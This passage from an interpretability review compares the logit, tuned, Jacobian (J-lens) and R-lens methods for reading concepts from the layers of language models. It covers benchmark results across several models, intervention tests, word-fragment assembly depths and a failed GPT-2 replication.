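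A later method, the J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, in *Circuits Updates*), filters the average by position. It sorts each layer's states into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these into one matrix using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but unlike them, it learns from examples with known intermediate concepts. Petrowitsch and colleagues give the example of a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, where the lens should return the organ. Some of the J++ lens's advantage could come from learning to find such concepts.

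### What the R-lens changes

The R-lens, from August 2026, addresses the errors within each text's Jacobian. It changes three rules in the backward pass and leaves the model and the averaging as they were. The changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among the inputs that produced it.

- The first rule concerns normalization. A simple normalization turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8) by dividing by the length, and it turns (6, 8) into the same thing. Stretching the state has no effect, so the derivative in that direction is zero, and multiplying the derivative by the state gives zero as well. The R-lens treats the divisor as a constant, so the product gives (0.6, 0.8), the actual output.
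- The second rule concerns SiLU. The R-lens treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, so the slope at $x=-2$ becomes 0.12 instead of −0.09. Multiplying by the input now gives −0.24, the correct output.
- The third rule concerns gates. Many feed-forward blocks multiply two quantities that both depend on the state. If these are 3 and 2, the output is 6, but an ordinary derivative counts the full product once for each quantity and arrives at 12. The R-lens gives each of them half the credit, which brings the total back to 6.

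With these rules, multiplying the backward pass by the input reproduces what each of these steps computed. Some networks have this property without any changes. In a comment on the review, Golden points out that the Jacobian exactly reproduces the output of a network built only from ReLUs and linear layers without constant terms. A ReLU either passes a number on or replaces it with zero.

The match is exact only for the state at which a researcher computes the derivative. Like the J-lens, the R-lens then averages over many texts and applies the result to a new state, so effects can still cancel. The R-lens also leaves the attention calculation unchanged. That may matter less, since Gurnee and colleagues got similar results from the J-lens when they held the attention patterns fixed.

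### What the R-lens finds

For each model, the R-lens was computed alongside an ordinary J-lens. According to the *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* collection, both lenses in a pair use the same 25 texts and the same forward pass, so only the backward pass differs.

In the developers' examples, the difference is often large:

| Token where they read the state | Word | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
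| "sushi" | "Japan" | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | "basketball" | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| "aganst", a misspelling | "against" | First at layer 4 | Never |
| "Verona" | "Italy" | First around layer 5 | Ranked below 1,000th |
| In a text that mentions Albert Einstein | "physicists" | In the top ten around layers 6–17 | Not in the top ten |

Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, so layer 20 is just under a third of the way through, about where Gurnee and colleagues' readouts became clear. Layer 4 is well within the range they found noisy.

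The early R-lens readouts also contained far fewer "trash tokens", the developers' term for output such as stray punctuation and unrelated word fragments. Many of the words that replaced them were the current token or something close to it. For example, the lens returned "fifth" after "fourth". These readouts make sense, but a researcher learns little more from them than from the logit lens when it repeats the input.

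The developers also tested whether each lens could find a known concept. The tests used two-step factual questions, prompts in other languages, passages that suggest an idea without naming it, misspellings, and couplets with the second line still unwritten, where the concept was that line's rhyme word. A lens succeeded at a layer if the concept was among its top ten words.

On this measure, the R-lens did better in six of the eight models. The layer counts in the table follow from the settings listed in the collection. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward blocks but uses only a few for any one token.

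| Model | Type | Layers | Did the R-lens do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Dense | 32 | No |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dense | 32 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | 64 | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Dense | 64 | Yes |
| Gemma-3-27B | Dense | 62 | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 40 | No |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Mixture of experts | 48 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Mixture of experts | 43 | Yes, by the most |

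The two exceptions are the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model. The J-lens itself may also be of little use in small models. An attempt to replicate it on GPT-2 failed, according to *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*.

The table doesn't strongly support the idea that errors build up from layer to layer. If they did, the R-lens should help most in the deepest models, but the biggest gain came in a model with 43 layers rather than one with 64. The R-lens also helped in Qwen3.5-9B but not in the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, though both have 32 layers. The rules may correct errors that depend more on a model's size than on its depth, or small models may have less for any lens to find in their early layers.

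The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also less clear-cut, because part of the R-lens's advantage over the ordinary J-lens may come from selection. For this model and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the developers tried several versions of the R-lens and kept the one that gave the best readouts, but they did not tune the J-lens this way. The chosen version quadruples the contribution of one feed-forward block that the model uses for every token. Selection can't explain the gains in the dense models, where the developers used the three standard rules.

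The choice of lens also affects how the layers seem to divide into stages. When the developers compared each lens's directions across the layers of Qwen3.6-27B, they found four or five distinct bands with the J-lens and two or three with the R-lens. The lenses differed most in the early layers. Some boundaries between stages may therefore come from how the J-lens computes its directions, so researchers should check them with another method.

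### Whether the model uses the early directions

A lens could return sensible words from patterns that the model does not use. To test this, the developers took 30 two-step questions and found each lens's direction for the intermediate concept. They removed the state's component along that direction, had the model answer eight times, and used a language model to grade the answers.

In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction from every layer reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. Removing the directions from only the first half of the layers gave the same result, except in the two smaller mixture-of-experts models. The largest drop was again in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. So the R-lens directions seem to lie closer to what these models use when they answer.

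The experiment provides less evidence about the earliest readings. The first half of a 64-layer model runs to layer 32, well past the noisy range, so the loss of accuracy could come entirely from layers where the J-lens also works. The developers also intervened at the second-to-last token of each prompt. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", that token is "originated", but the early reading of "Japan" was at "sushi". Removing the "Japan" direction at "sushi" in layers 2 to 13, where the J-lens does not yet show the word, would test that reading directly.

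The developers also used probes to estimate the earliest layer at which a lens could succeed. They trained each probe to distinguish ten concepts of one kind, such as ten famous athletes, and recorded the first layer at which it was at least 99% accurate. The R-lens identified the concepts at earlier layers than the J-lens did, and much closer to the layers recorded for the probes.

They call this bound crude, and for landmarks the R-lens found the concept before the probe reached 99%. The bound also measures something slightly different from what the lens has to find. A probe can tell ten athletes apart by their names without any information about their sports, whereas the lens has to return "basketball". A fairer probe would predict the sport itself, as in the Pythia experiments, and be tested on athletes who weren't in its training set.

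### Word associations or computed content

The developers conclude from the R-lens's success that early layers clearly contain content that could be put into words. But some of these words could come from fixed associations. "Sushi" is closely linked to "Japan" regardless of context, so the vector the model looks up for "sushi" may already point partly towards "Japan". A lens could then return "Japan" at layer 2 even if the first two layers had computed nothing about the question.

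"Verona" and "Italy" have the same problem, as do "Einstein" and "physicists". Gurnee and colleagues note that the state at the very start holds little more than the identity of the current token. A lens applies the same matrix to every state at a given layer, so before the model has used any context, the same token always gets the same readout. A researcher could run the R-lens on the bare embedding and use the result as a baseline. If "Japan" is already near the top of that baseline, its appearance at layer 2 is not evidence of computation.

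The misspelling is better evidence that the model has computed something. Because "aganst" is a rare string, a tokenizer probably splits it into fragments, and the last fragment alone would be a weak clue to "against". The model would then have to combine the fragments before any lens could rank the right word first. It could plausibly have done this by layer 4, because Llama2-7B combines the fragments of most split words within its first six layers. If so, the J-lens missed a word that the model had already assembled, and slow assembly can't explain the failure.

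"Michael Jordan" is an intermediate case. Identifying the player should require both names, but he is so famous that the model might associate "Jordan" alone with basketball. In Pythia 2.8B, attention had already moved information about "Michael" to the "Jordan" position by layer 1, so the timing doesn't show whether the model needed both names.

Even readings that depend on context call for caution, because the matrix in a lens stands in for the later layers, and those layers store facts of their own. A matrix that imitates them well might itself turn "sushi" into "Japan", even though the model does this only later. The review argues that the J-lens avoids this because a tiny nudge doesn't trigger further computation. That argument is weaker for the R-lens, whose rules are meant to account for the whole output of each step.

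Averaging should limit the problem. If a lens is computed from 25 ordinary texts, probably few or none of them are about Michael Jordan. Feed-forward units that respond mainly to Jordan would then be mostly inactive and contribute little to the matrix. Broader associations, such as those between foods and countries, could more easily remain after averaging.

One early reading seems harder to explain either way. On a two-step question, the R-lens returned a Chinese phrase meaning "what is this?" as early as layer 6, apparently while the model was working out what the question referred to. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes similar phrases in Qwen3.6-27B that seem to affect how the model interprets ambiguous sentences. Such a phrase describes a task and isn't obviously associated with any word in the prompt. The evidence for this is preliminary, though, and rests on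 a few examples.

People who share a surname would provide a cleaner test. Magic Johnson played basketball, Randy Johnson played baseball, and Dustin Johnson plays golf. A fixed association with the token "Johnson" would give the same sport for all three. If the R-lens returned the right sport for each at layer 4, the state would have to contain information from the first name. Patching the state at "Johnson" from one prompt into another at the same layer would then show whether the model already uses that information to name the sport.

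## Does correcting the coordinates recover what a layer holds?

If early readouts fail only because directions are rotated, a map that rotates them back should recover something about the text at every depth. But a map can also improve a readout without using the text, for instance by shifting every reading towards common words. A test for basis mismatch should therefore check whether the corrected readout changes in the right way when the text changes.

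### Three lenses on the same prompts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on six sets of prompts, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that is known in advance and is a single token. They looked for the concept at one chosen position in each prompt.

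The table gives an example of each kind of prompt. The arithmetic example comes from *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* and the others from *R-lens*, which uses similar prompts.

| Prompt set | Example | Concept | J-lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars | Modest |
| Association | Strangers point their phones at a woman buying groceries | fame | Modest |
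| Other languages | The opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | small | Substantial |
| Order of operations | (3 + 4) × 2 | seven | Substantial |
| Poetry | A couplet whose first line ends in "fog" | dog | Substantial |
| Misspellings | "resturant" | restaurant | Substantial |

A lens recovers a concept at $k$ if the concept is among the lens's top $k$ words at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues computed the share of concepts recovered for a range of values of $k$ and plotted it against $\log k$. Their score is the area under this curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. Because of the logarithm, moving a concept from rank 100 to rank 10 raises the score as much as moving it from rank 10 to rank 1.

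The J-lens scored highest on all six sets and the tuned lens lowest. On the association and poetry prompts, the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. It learns only to predict the next token, which at those positions is a full stop or a line break and gives no hint of the concept.

Success at any layer counts, so a lens can get a perfect score by working at a single layer in the second half of the model. The scores therefore show that the J-lens finds more concepts, but not that it finds them earlier.

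For their side-by-side examples, the researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so a layer's number is its percentage depth. On the question about the fourth planet, the J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The J-lens's readouts were mostly noise before about layer 38. So the J-lens made roughly another fifth of the model's depth readable, but the first third stayed unreadable.

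Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens finds. On the two-step facts, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either other lens's direction for that concept.

A second intervention swaps two concepts. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are a lens's vectors for "Mars" and "Earth". The state's coordinates along them are $c=V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and the altered state is

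$$h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two coordinates. If they were 5 for "Mars" and 1 for "Earth", they become 1 and 5, and the rest of the state stays the same. The swap succeeds if the model then gives the answer for the new planet, such as "blue" instead of "red". J-lens swaps succeeded substantially more often than swaps with the other lenses in models of three sizes.

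The J-lens vector for "Mars" comes from effects on the word "Mars", while the test measures effects on the answer, so this advantage doesn't simply follow from how the J-lens works.

### Agreement between the lenses

Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lenses with one another on ordinary text. They measured how often the lenses' top words matched, how much their distributions differed, and whether their vectors for the same token pointed in the same direction.

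| Layers (% of depth) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0–33 | No two lenses agree on the top word. The logit and tuned lenses have nearly parallel vectors (cosine about 0.9), and the J-lens's are almost perpendicular to both. |
| 38–58 | The cosine between J-lens and logit-lens vectors rises from near 0 to about 0.7, but their top words still rarely match. |
| 62–92 | The J-lens and the logit lens converge. The tuned lens still gives different readouts. |
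| Last few | All three return the predicted next token. |

The first row looks contradictory, since the logit and tuned lenses have nearly the same directions but return different words. The explanation is that the cosine compares only the matrix part of the tuned lens, $A_\ell$, and leaves out its constant $b_\ell$. When the researchers removed the constant, the KL divergence between the two lenses fell almost to zero in these layers. The matrix was close to the identity, so the tuned lens was roughly

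$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

Suppose the logit lens gives "the", "vah" and "valea" scores of 0, 3 and 1 for one text and 0, 1 and 3 for another, so its top words are "vah" and "valea". If the constant adds 5 to the score for "the", the top word becomes "the" for both texts. The predictions improve because "the" is often right and the fragments almost never are, but the improvement comes entirely from a number that is the same for every text.

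The tuned lens's matrix could have turned the directions in any way, but in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, training left them almost unchanged. This is a serious problem for the claim that basis mismatch fully explains the noise in early-layer readouts.

The early layers may still hold information that the tuned lens doesn't decode. Knowing Jordan's sport hardly helps predict the token right after "Michael Jordan", which might be a comma or a verb, so learning to decode the sport there would barely reduce the tuned lens's training error. In Pythia 2.8B, a classifier trained to find the sport succeeded at that position by layer 6. The near-identity matrix is evidence only that the early layers hold little linear information about the next token.

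Training could also have stopped too soon. In the original recipe, each map starts as the identity and trains for only 250 steps, and a constant may be easier to learn than a matrix with millions of entries. Training the early maps for longer would test this.

### Common words in early layers

Gupta and colleagues interpret the tuned lens's early readouts very differently. They applied the lenses released by its original developers to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top words were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about 33% of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these early top words had changed by the final layer.

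The researchers call this "guess-then-refine". They think the model has gathered little context by an early layer, so it first guesses the words that are most common overall and later replaces them with words that fit the text.

Gurnee and colleagues' result suggests that the lens's constant is another source of the common words. The constant stands in for the average of what the later layers add, so the model may well favour common words at some point. But if that preference comes from later layers, the common words are not the early layer's prediction.

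Gupta and colleagues did check whether the lens was responsible. They averaged its probability for each token over many texts and found that the averages closely matched those of the final layer. They conclude that the lens doesn't give common words too much probability. However, a lens that ignored its input could pass this check perfectly. If $p$ is the model's final distribution for a text, $\bar p$ is its average over texts, and $q$ is a fixed distribution that the lens returns every time, then

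$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the lens, and the second is zero when $q=\bar p$. So a lens without any information does best by returning the final layer's average distribution, which is what the check tests for. Its top word would then always be the most probable word on average.

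In another check, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B and reduced the influence of the word "the" on the training loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top word in the early layers. This is better evidence, because it rules out the simplest explanation, that the lens favours "the" only because the word is so frequent in the training data. But the lens can't adjust "the" separately from other words, because its constant acts through the model's fixed unembedding. If common words have similar unembedding vectors, a constant that promotes "of" and "and" will also promote "the". Reducing the influence of all the common words together would be a stronger test.

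Gupta and colleagues also argue that a bias from training should appear at every layer, since the training loss is the same everywhere, whereas common words dominate only in early layers. But a lens defaults to common words only where it can't extract a better prediction. The same pattern would therefore appear whether the early layers contained a guess or the lens couldn't read them.

### Reconciling the two results

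The observations themselves are compatible. A tuned lens can return common words because its constant promotes them, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test the lens without the constant. The logit lens has no such constant, and common words were a minority of its early readouts in their results, which fits this explanation.

It is less clear whether the tuned lens also ignores its input in the open models. At the first layers of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models, the lenses that Lombardo and colleagues trained matched the model's final choice at 20–33% of positions. A lens that always returned the same word would almost certainly match less often. "The" makes up only 4–5% of ordinary text. Models predict common words more often than they occur, but even the ten most frequent tokens together account for only about a third of Pythia's predictions. The lens's matrix must therefore be using some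 information from the state, at least in the Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models.

It may be using only the current token, as in predicting "States" from "United". The disagreement could come partly from differences between models or in how long the researchers trained their lenses, but neither result shows that early layers contain a guess based on context.

To settle this, researchers could compare the tuned lens with two simpler predictors on the same model. One would return the average distribution $\bar p$ for every text. The other would know only the current token and return the average distribution over all positions with that token. The amount by which the lens beats the fixed distribution is

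$$G_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big],$$

where $q_\ell$ is now the lens's distribution at layer $\ell$. If $G_\ell$ is near zero, the lens has learned nothing from the state. If the lens beats the fixed distribution but not the predictor that knows the current token, it has decoded the token and no context. Only a lens that beats both would support the idea that an early layer makes a guess from context.

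Researchers could compare all three lenses on an open model using mostly existing tools. Neuronpedia's online tool, *Jacobian lens*, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models, including some from the Llama family, for which Gupta and colleagues used ready-made tuned lenses.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) uses a similar control for images. An adapter feeds six images of dogs and six of cats into a language model with 743 billion total parameters. The score is how often a lens ranks "dog" above "cat" on the parts of an image that show a dog, minus how often it does so on the parts that show a cat, so a lens that ranks "dog" higher regardless of the image scores zero.

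The J-lens distinguished between the animals from the first layer onwards. The logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50, and until about layer 45 it ranked "dog" above "cat" even when the input was a cat. This is good evidence that a change of coordinates can hide input-dependent content in early layers. The content was already in the input, though, so the result doesn't show that the early layers had computed anything. If the developers trained the adapter through the model's gradients, it may also write along directions that the J-lens reads unusually well.

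The result didn't carry over to three smaller Qwen models. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions, the J-lens separated the animals only weakly, and the separation shrank with depth. In the 4-billion-parameter version, it separated them only in the last layers. In all three, the logit lens worked better late in the model.

### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

The tuned lens has a different problem in the middle layers, where it ranks predictions of the output above intermediate concepts. On the question about the fourth planet, it returned "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the J-lens was still returning "color" and "Mars". On a protein sequence it returned the next letter, and on a couplet it returned a blank space. The intermediate concepts sometimes appeared lower in its list.

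Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens predicts what kind of word the answer will be and returns the most likely word of that kind. If so, "red" at layer 38 may mean only that the answer is a colour. Asking about a planet of another colour would test this. If the tuned lens still returned "red" there, it would have decoded only the type of answer and supplied the specific colour from its training.

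*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains that the lenses differ because one uses regression and the other uses differentiation. Regression estimates the final state given that the model is now representing Mars, so its best estimate includes anything that later layers usually compute from Mars, such as its colour. A derivative measures only the effect of a tiny nudge towards Mars, which is too small to set off that later computation.

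A simple model shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be the strength of "Mars" in the state, and suppose it is 1 in the 1% of texts that involve Mars and 0 in all the others. The residual stream carries $x$ to the output unchanged, where it becomes the score for "Mars". A later feed-forward block adds

$$\max(0,\,4x-2)$$

to the score for "red", which is 2 when Mars is present and 0 otherwise. The best-fitting line for "red" therefore has a slope of 2, and the line for "Mars" has a slope of 1. Applied to a text about Mars, the regression ranks "red" first.

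The derivative for "red" is 4 in texts about Mars and 0 in the rest, so its average is only

$$0.01\times 4+0.99\times 0=0.04.$$

The derivative for "Mars" is 1 everywhere, so the averaged derivative ranks "Mars" first. This average avoids skipping ahead because the later computation is inactive in most texts. If half of all texts involved Mars, the average derivative for "red" would also be 2, and the J-lens would skip ahead. The J-lens should therefore be most reliable for specific facts and less reliable for associations that appear in many texts.

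The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output probabilities rather than to predict the final state by linear regression, but the same reasoning applies, because it learns to use any information that helps predict the output.

The review's distinction would disappear if the average derivative and the best-fitting slope were equal in practice, as they are argued to be for Gaussian states. They differ in this example because a concept that is absent from most texts has a distribution far from Gaussian. Yan and colleagues treat such a difference as an error in the J-lens, but here it keeps the J-lens from returning the answer too soon.

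Gurnee and colleagues' template lens provides some evidence for this account. To find a direction for a word, they had Claude write passages that end just before the word, averaged the model's states at those points, subtracted the average for other words, and corrected for how the states vary overall. If the states were Gaussian, this would give approximately the J-lens, but the template lens sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. Both methods rely on correlations, which seems a more likely cause of the skipping than some detail of how the tuned lens is trained.

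The tuned lens may also skip ahead when it reads the small model in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*. When that model completes the phrase about the best and the worst of times, the lens decodes a unit in layer 3 as promoting "worst" and a unit in layer 5 as "opposite", so the answer appears two layers before the operation that should produce it. We would expect this order from a lens that skips ahead, but the model could also have memorized the phrase, in which case layer 3 really does promote "worst".

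Derivatives have a weakness of their own, because they depend on how a model would respond to states that never occur. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) distinguishes changes that keep a state on the curved surface where real states lie from changes that take it off the surface. Suppose all real states $(x,y)$ lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, and compare the functions

$$f=y\qquad\text{and}\qquad g=y+x(x^2+y^2-1).$$

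$f$ and $g$ are equal everywhere on the circle, because the bracket is zero there, but the average derivative of $f$ is $(0,1)$ and that of $g$ is $(1,1)$. Two models could therefore behave identically on all real texts and still have different J-lenses. How much this affects trained models is an open question.

### Future tokens or better coordinates

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens corrects the coordinates and accounts for effects on later tokens. According to the review, versions of the J-lens that were restricted to the current position recovered concepts only slightly better than the logit lens did, so most of the J-lens's advantage came from including future tokens.

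If so, much of the J-lens's advantage isn't evidence for basis mismatch. But the scores count success at any layer, and most concepts are still present in late layers, where the coordinates need little correction. The review reports that Gurnee and colleagues found the restricted J-lens better than the logit lens in earlier layers when they examined the readouts directly.

Future tokens seem to matter less in Qwen3-8B. When Yan and colleagues rebuilt the J-lens using only each position's effect on itself, their score for finding intermediate concepts fell only from 18.7 to 17.1. Using only effects on other positions lowered it to 15.0. Their score counts every layer and position at which a concept appears, while Gurnee and colleagues' score requires the concept to appear at only one layer, so the two results may not conflict. Recomputing both scores on the same model, separately for early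 and late layers, would show how much of the gain comes from the coordinates.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

The self-described beginner who tested the logit lens on GPT-2 small also tested the J-lens there and found that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. The J-lens's median rank for the model's own next token was in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's median rank never exceeded 43. On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did better at only one of 23 layers, by one rank.

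A coding mistake is unlikely to explain this. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity replaced the Jacobian. Its derivatives also matched the measured effects of small changes to the network. The first version used only 30 texts, but using 150 made little difference.

Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, so a few unusual positions had evidently distorted the average Jacobian. The J-lens still performed worse at every layer.

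Next-token rank is a poor test of the J-lens, however. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but the best at finding intermediate concepts. Yan and colleagues counted how many consecutive layers of Qwen3-8B, going back from the output, had the actual next token as the J-lens's top word, and the average was less than one. The theory of Ostrow and colleagues predicts this weakness, because averaging over later positions suppresses effects that last for only one token.

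The GPT-2 experiment included a second test, closer to the J-lens's purpose, which used the state at layer 9 to predict the tokens one to five places ahead. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats, so it gave the correct token a probability at least 3,000 times lower. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew with distance, from about 5 nats to about 7.

These results are harder to dismiss, because the J-lens should have an advantage on later tokens. But log probability heavily penalizes a lens that is confidently wrong, and the J-lens isn't built to give accurate probabilities. It ranks words by their average effect over many texts, whereas the test scores it on the exact words of one text. Gurnee and colleagues' claim is about intermediate concepts, so a direct test would use two-step questions or misspellings that GPT-2 can handle. There may be few such questions,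 since GPT-2 is a small model from 2019.

The experiment is more useful as a warning that a lens's rank on this test depends partly on whether it favours common or rare tokens. The J-lens includes the same constant from GPT-2's final step that made the logit lens look better by favouring common tokens. The constant has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. Subtracting it at layer 0 worsened the J-lens's median rank from 2,759 to 40,992, while randomly ordering GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a median rank of about 25,000. The J-lens did much worse than chance without the constant, presumably because it then favoured rare tokens and the correct next token is usually a common one.

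The same bias can make a useless lens look good. A J-lens reduced to the largest 1% of its matrix entries beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But it returned only nine different top words across 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The entries that were kept belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. Counting the different top words is a quick way to detect such a lens.

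A word's rank can depend on the length of its unembedding vector as well as its frequency. The review suggests that English words may have longer vectors than their counterparts in other languages. Their scores would then vary more, so they would reach the top of the list more often even if the model had no preference for English.

Researchers can correct for all of these effects by comparing a word's rank with its rank on similar prompts that don't call for it. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they asked Claude to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept often reached the top of the J-lens's list, but almost never did without the instruction. The copied text was the same in both cases, so the word's frequency can't explain the difference.

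## Does word assembly last as long as the readouts fail?

The Jacobian lens corrects for changes of coordinates, yet in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it returns mostly noise for the first third of the layers. If early layers are hard to read because they are still joining word fragments, the joining should continue for about as many layers as the noise. No study seems to have set out to measure both in one model, so the comparison below combines results from different models, and its conclusions are inferences.

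### Comparing the depths

The table gives each depth as a share of the model's layers. For word assembly, it uses the 80% threshold from Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments. For the lenses, it uses the depth at which researchers began to get readable output.

| Model family | Joins two fragments | Joins four fragments | Logit lens readable | J-lens readable | R-lens readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
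| GPT-2 XL | 15% | 35% | About 50% | – | – |
| GPT-Neo | 21% (1.3B) | 46% (1.3B) | 66% (2.7B) | – | – |
| Llama | 6% (Llama2-7B) | 16% (Llama2-7B) | 69% (Llama-3-8B) | – | – |
| Gemma | 8% (Gemma-2-2B) | 19% (Gemma-2-2B) | After 76% (Gemma-3-4b) | 62% (Gemma-3-4b) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 62% | 38% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | – | – | 22–31% | 3–6% |

The lens figures in the first four rows come from nostalgebraist, Belrose and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and the *J-Space* explainer. The Claude figures come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Qwen figures come from the "sushi" and "Michael Jordan" examples in *R-lens*, assuming those examples used the same 64-layer model its developers used to compare layers.

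The lens columns combine results from several tests, some harder than others. The Gemma figures come from one prompt, and the Llama figure may just reflect when the model computes its answer.

Whether the logit lens can read an answer at intermediate layers depends heavily on the task. In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) found that correct factual answers in five model families typically emerged past 80% of the depth. Between 27% and 93% of them, depending on the model, never entered the logit lens's top ten at any intermediate layer. When the Qwen model classified sentiment instead, only 0.5% of the correct answers were missing in this way, compared with 86% for facts. So the logit lens can read some answers in the middle of a model, and it probably succeeds late with facts partly because the model computes them late.

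With those cautions, a rough estimate from the table is that joining two fragments takes up about a tenth of the layers where the logit lens fails in the Llama and Gemma families, and joining four takes up about a quarter. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, which assemble words more slowly, the shares are about 30% and 70%. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 assembled words at the same relative depths as Llama2-7B, joining two fragments would take up about a sixth of the layers where the J-lens fails. Joining six, which Llama2-7B does by 19% of its depth, would take up half.

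These percentages are probably too high for large models, because assembly seems to take a fixed number of layers. Busigin and Pinter tested three Pythia models with 16, 24 and 32 layers, and all three took 3 layers to assemble a word from two fragments, 5 from three and 6 from four. Six layers is 38% of the 16-layer model and 19% of the 32-layer model, and would be 9% of a 64-layer model. GPT-2 is similar, with the 48-layer version needing at most two more layers than the 36-layer one.

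Assembly also seems to finish at these depths, at least for short words. In Llama2-7B, removing any single feed-forward block after layer 3 left the final state of a two-fragment word almost as close to the intact word (0.93 or more) as it was with every block in place (0.95).

Assembly lasts only a little longer if it also includes names and the facts the model has learned about them. In Pythia 2.8B, the accuracy of a classifier for an athlete's sport levelled off around layer 8 of 32, 25% of the way through the model. Busigin and Pinter studied only words that were split artificially. Words that the tokenizer always splits could take more layers to assemble, although Kaplan and colleagues could decode many of them by layers 5 to 7 of Llama2-7B.

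Most words in ordinary English text need no assembly, and readouts from early layers fail on those too. Models that assemble words later don't clearly become readable later either. GPT-2 XL needs about twice as much of its depth as Llama2-7B to join word fragments, but the logit lens becomes readable earlier in GPT-2 XL than in Llama-3-8B. Word assembly can therefore explain some of the noise in roughly the first fifth of a modern model's layers, but the rest must have other causes.

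### What changes a third of the way in

Several statistics of the J-lens change at about the same depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues divide the model into an early band, a middle band from about 38% to 92% of its depth, and a short late band. They call the middle band the workspace, after a theory of how the brain makes information available to many processes at once.

| Statistic | Early band | Middle band | Late band |
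|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the lens vectors | Similar within the band | Similar within the band, different from the early one | Different again |
| Accuracy on the next token | Near zero | Small step up, then a slow rise | Steep rise |
| Peakedness of the readout | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence over positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Dimensionality of the lens vectors | Low | Much higher | Rises again |

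The first row compares how the J-lens arranges its words at different layers. Let $K_\ell$ be a matrix that lists how similar each pair of J-lens vectors is at layer $\ell$, after centring. The comparison between two layers, called centred kernel alignment, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(\ell,m)=\frac{\langle K_\ell,K_m\rangle_F}{\|K_\ell\|_F\,\|K_m\|_F}.$$

Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the similarity of any pair, so it leaves this measure at 1. The break between the early and middle bands must therefore involve more than a rotation. Each word has different neighbours in the two bands, at least as the lens arranges them.

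Peakedness is the excess kurtosis of the scores the lens gives to the vocabulary. It is zero when the scores follow a bell curve, as they roughly would if they were random. It would be about 4.7 if ten words in a vocabulary of 100,000 stood 15 standard deviations above the average and the rest followed a bell curve. The near-zero values in the early band mean that hardly any words stand out.

The researchers measured persistence by how often the lens's top word stayed the same at nearby positions, compared with positions in shuffled order. A topic should persist for many tokens, while a prediction of the next token should change at each one. Dimensionality is the share of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the lens vectors.

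Gurnee and colleagues also estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at once by counting how many improve a reconstruction of the state more than random directions do. The count was near zero in the first third of the layers and levelled off at about 25 in the middle band.

The boundary may be less sharp than it looks. The sampled layers are about four percentage points apart, and the researchers warn that this spacing exaggerates it. In some models the transition was more gradual, with smaller blocks inside the large ones.

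### Whether the lens produces the boundary

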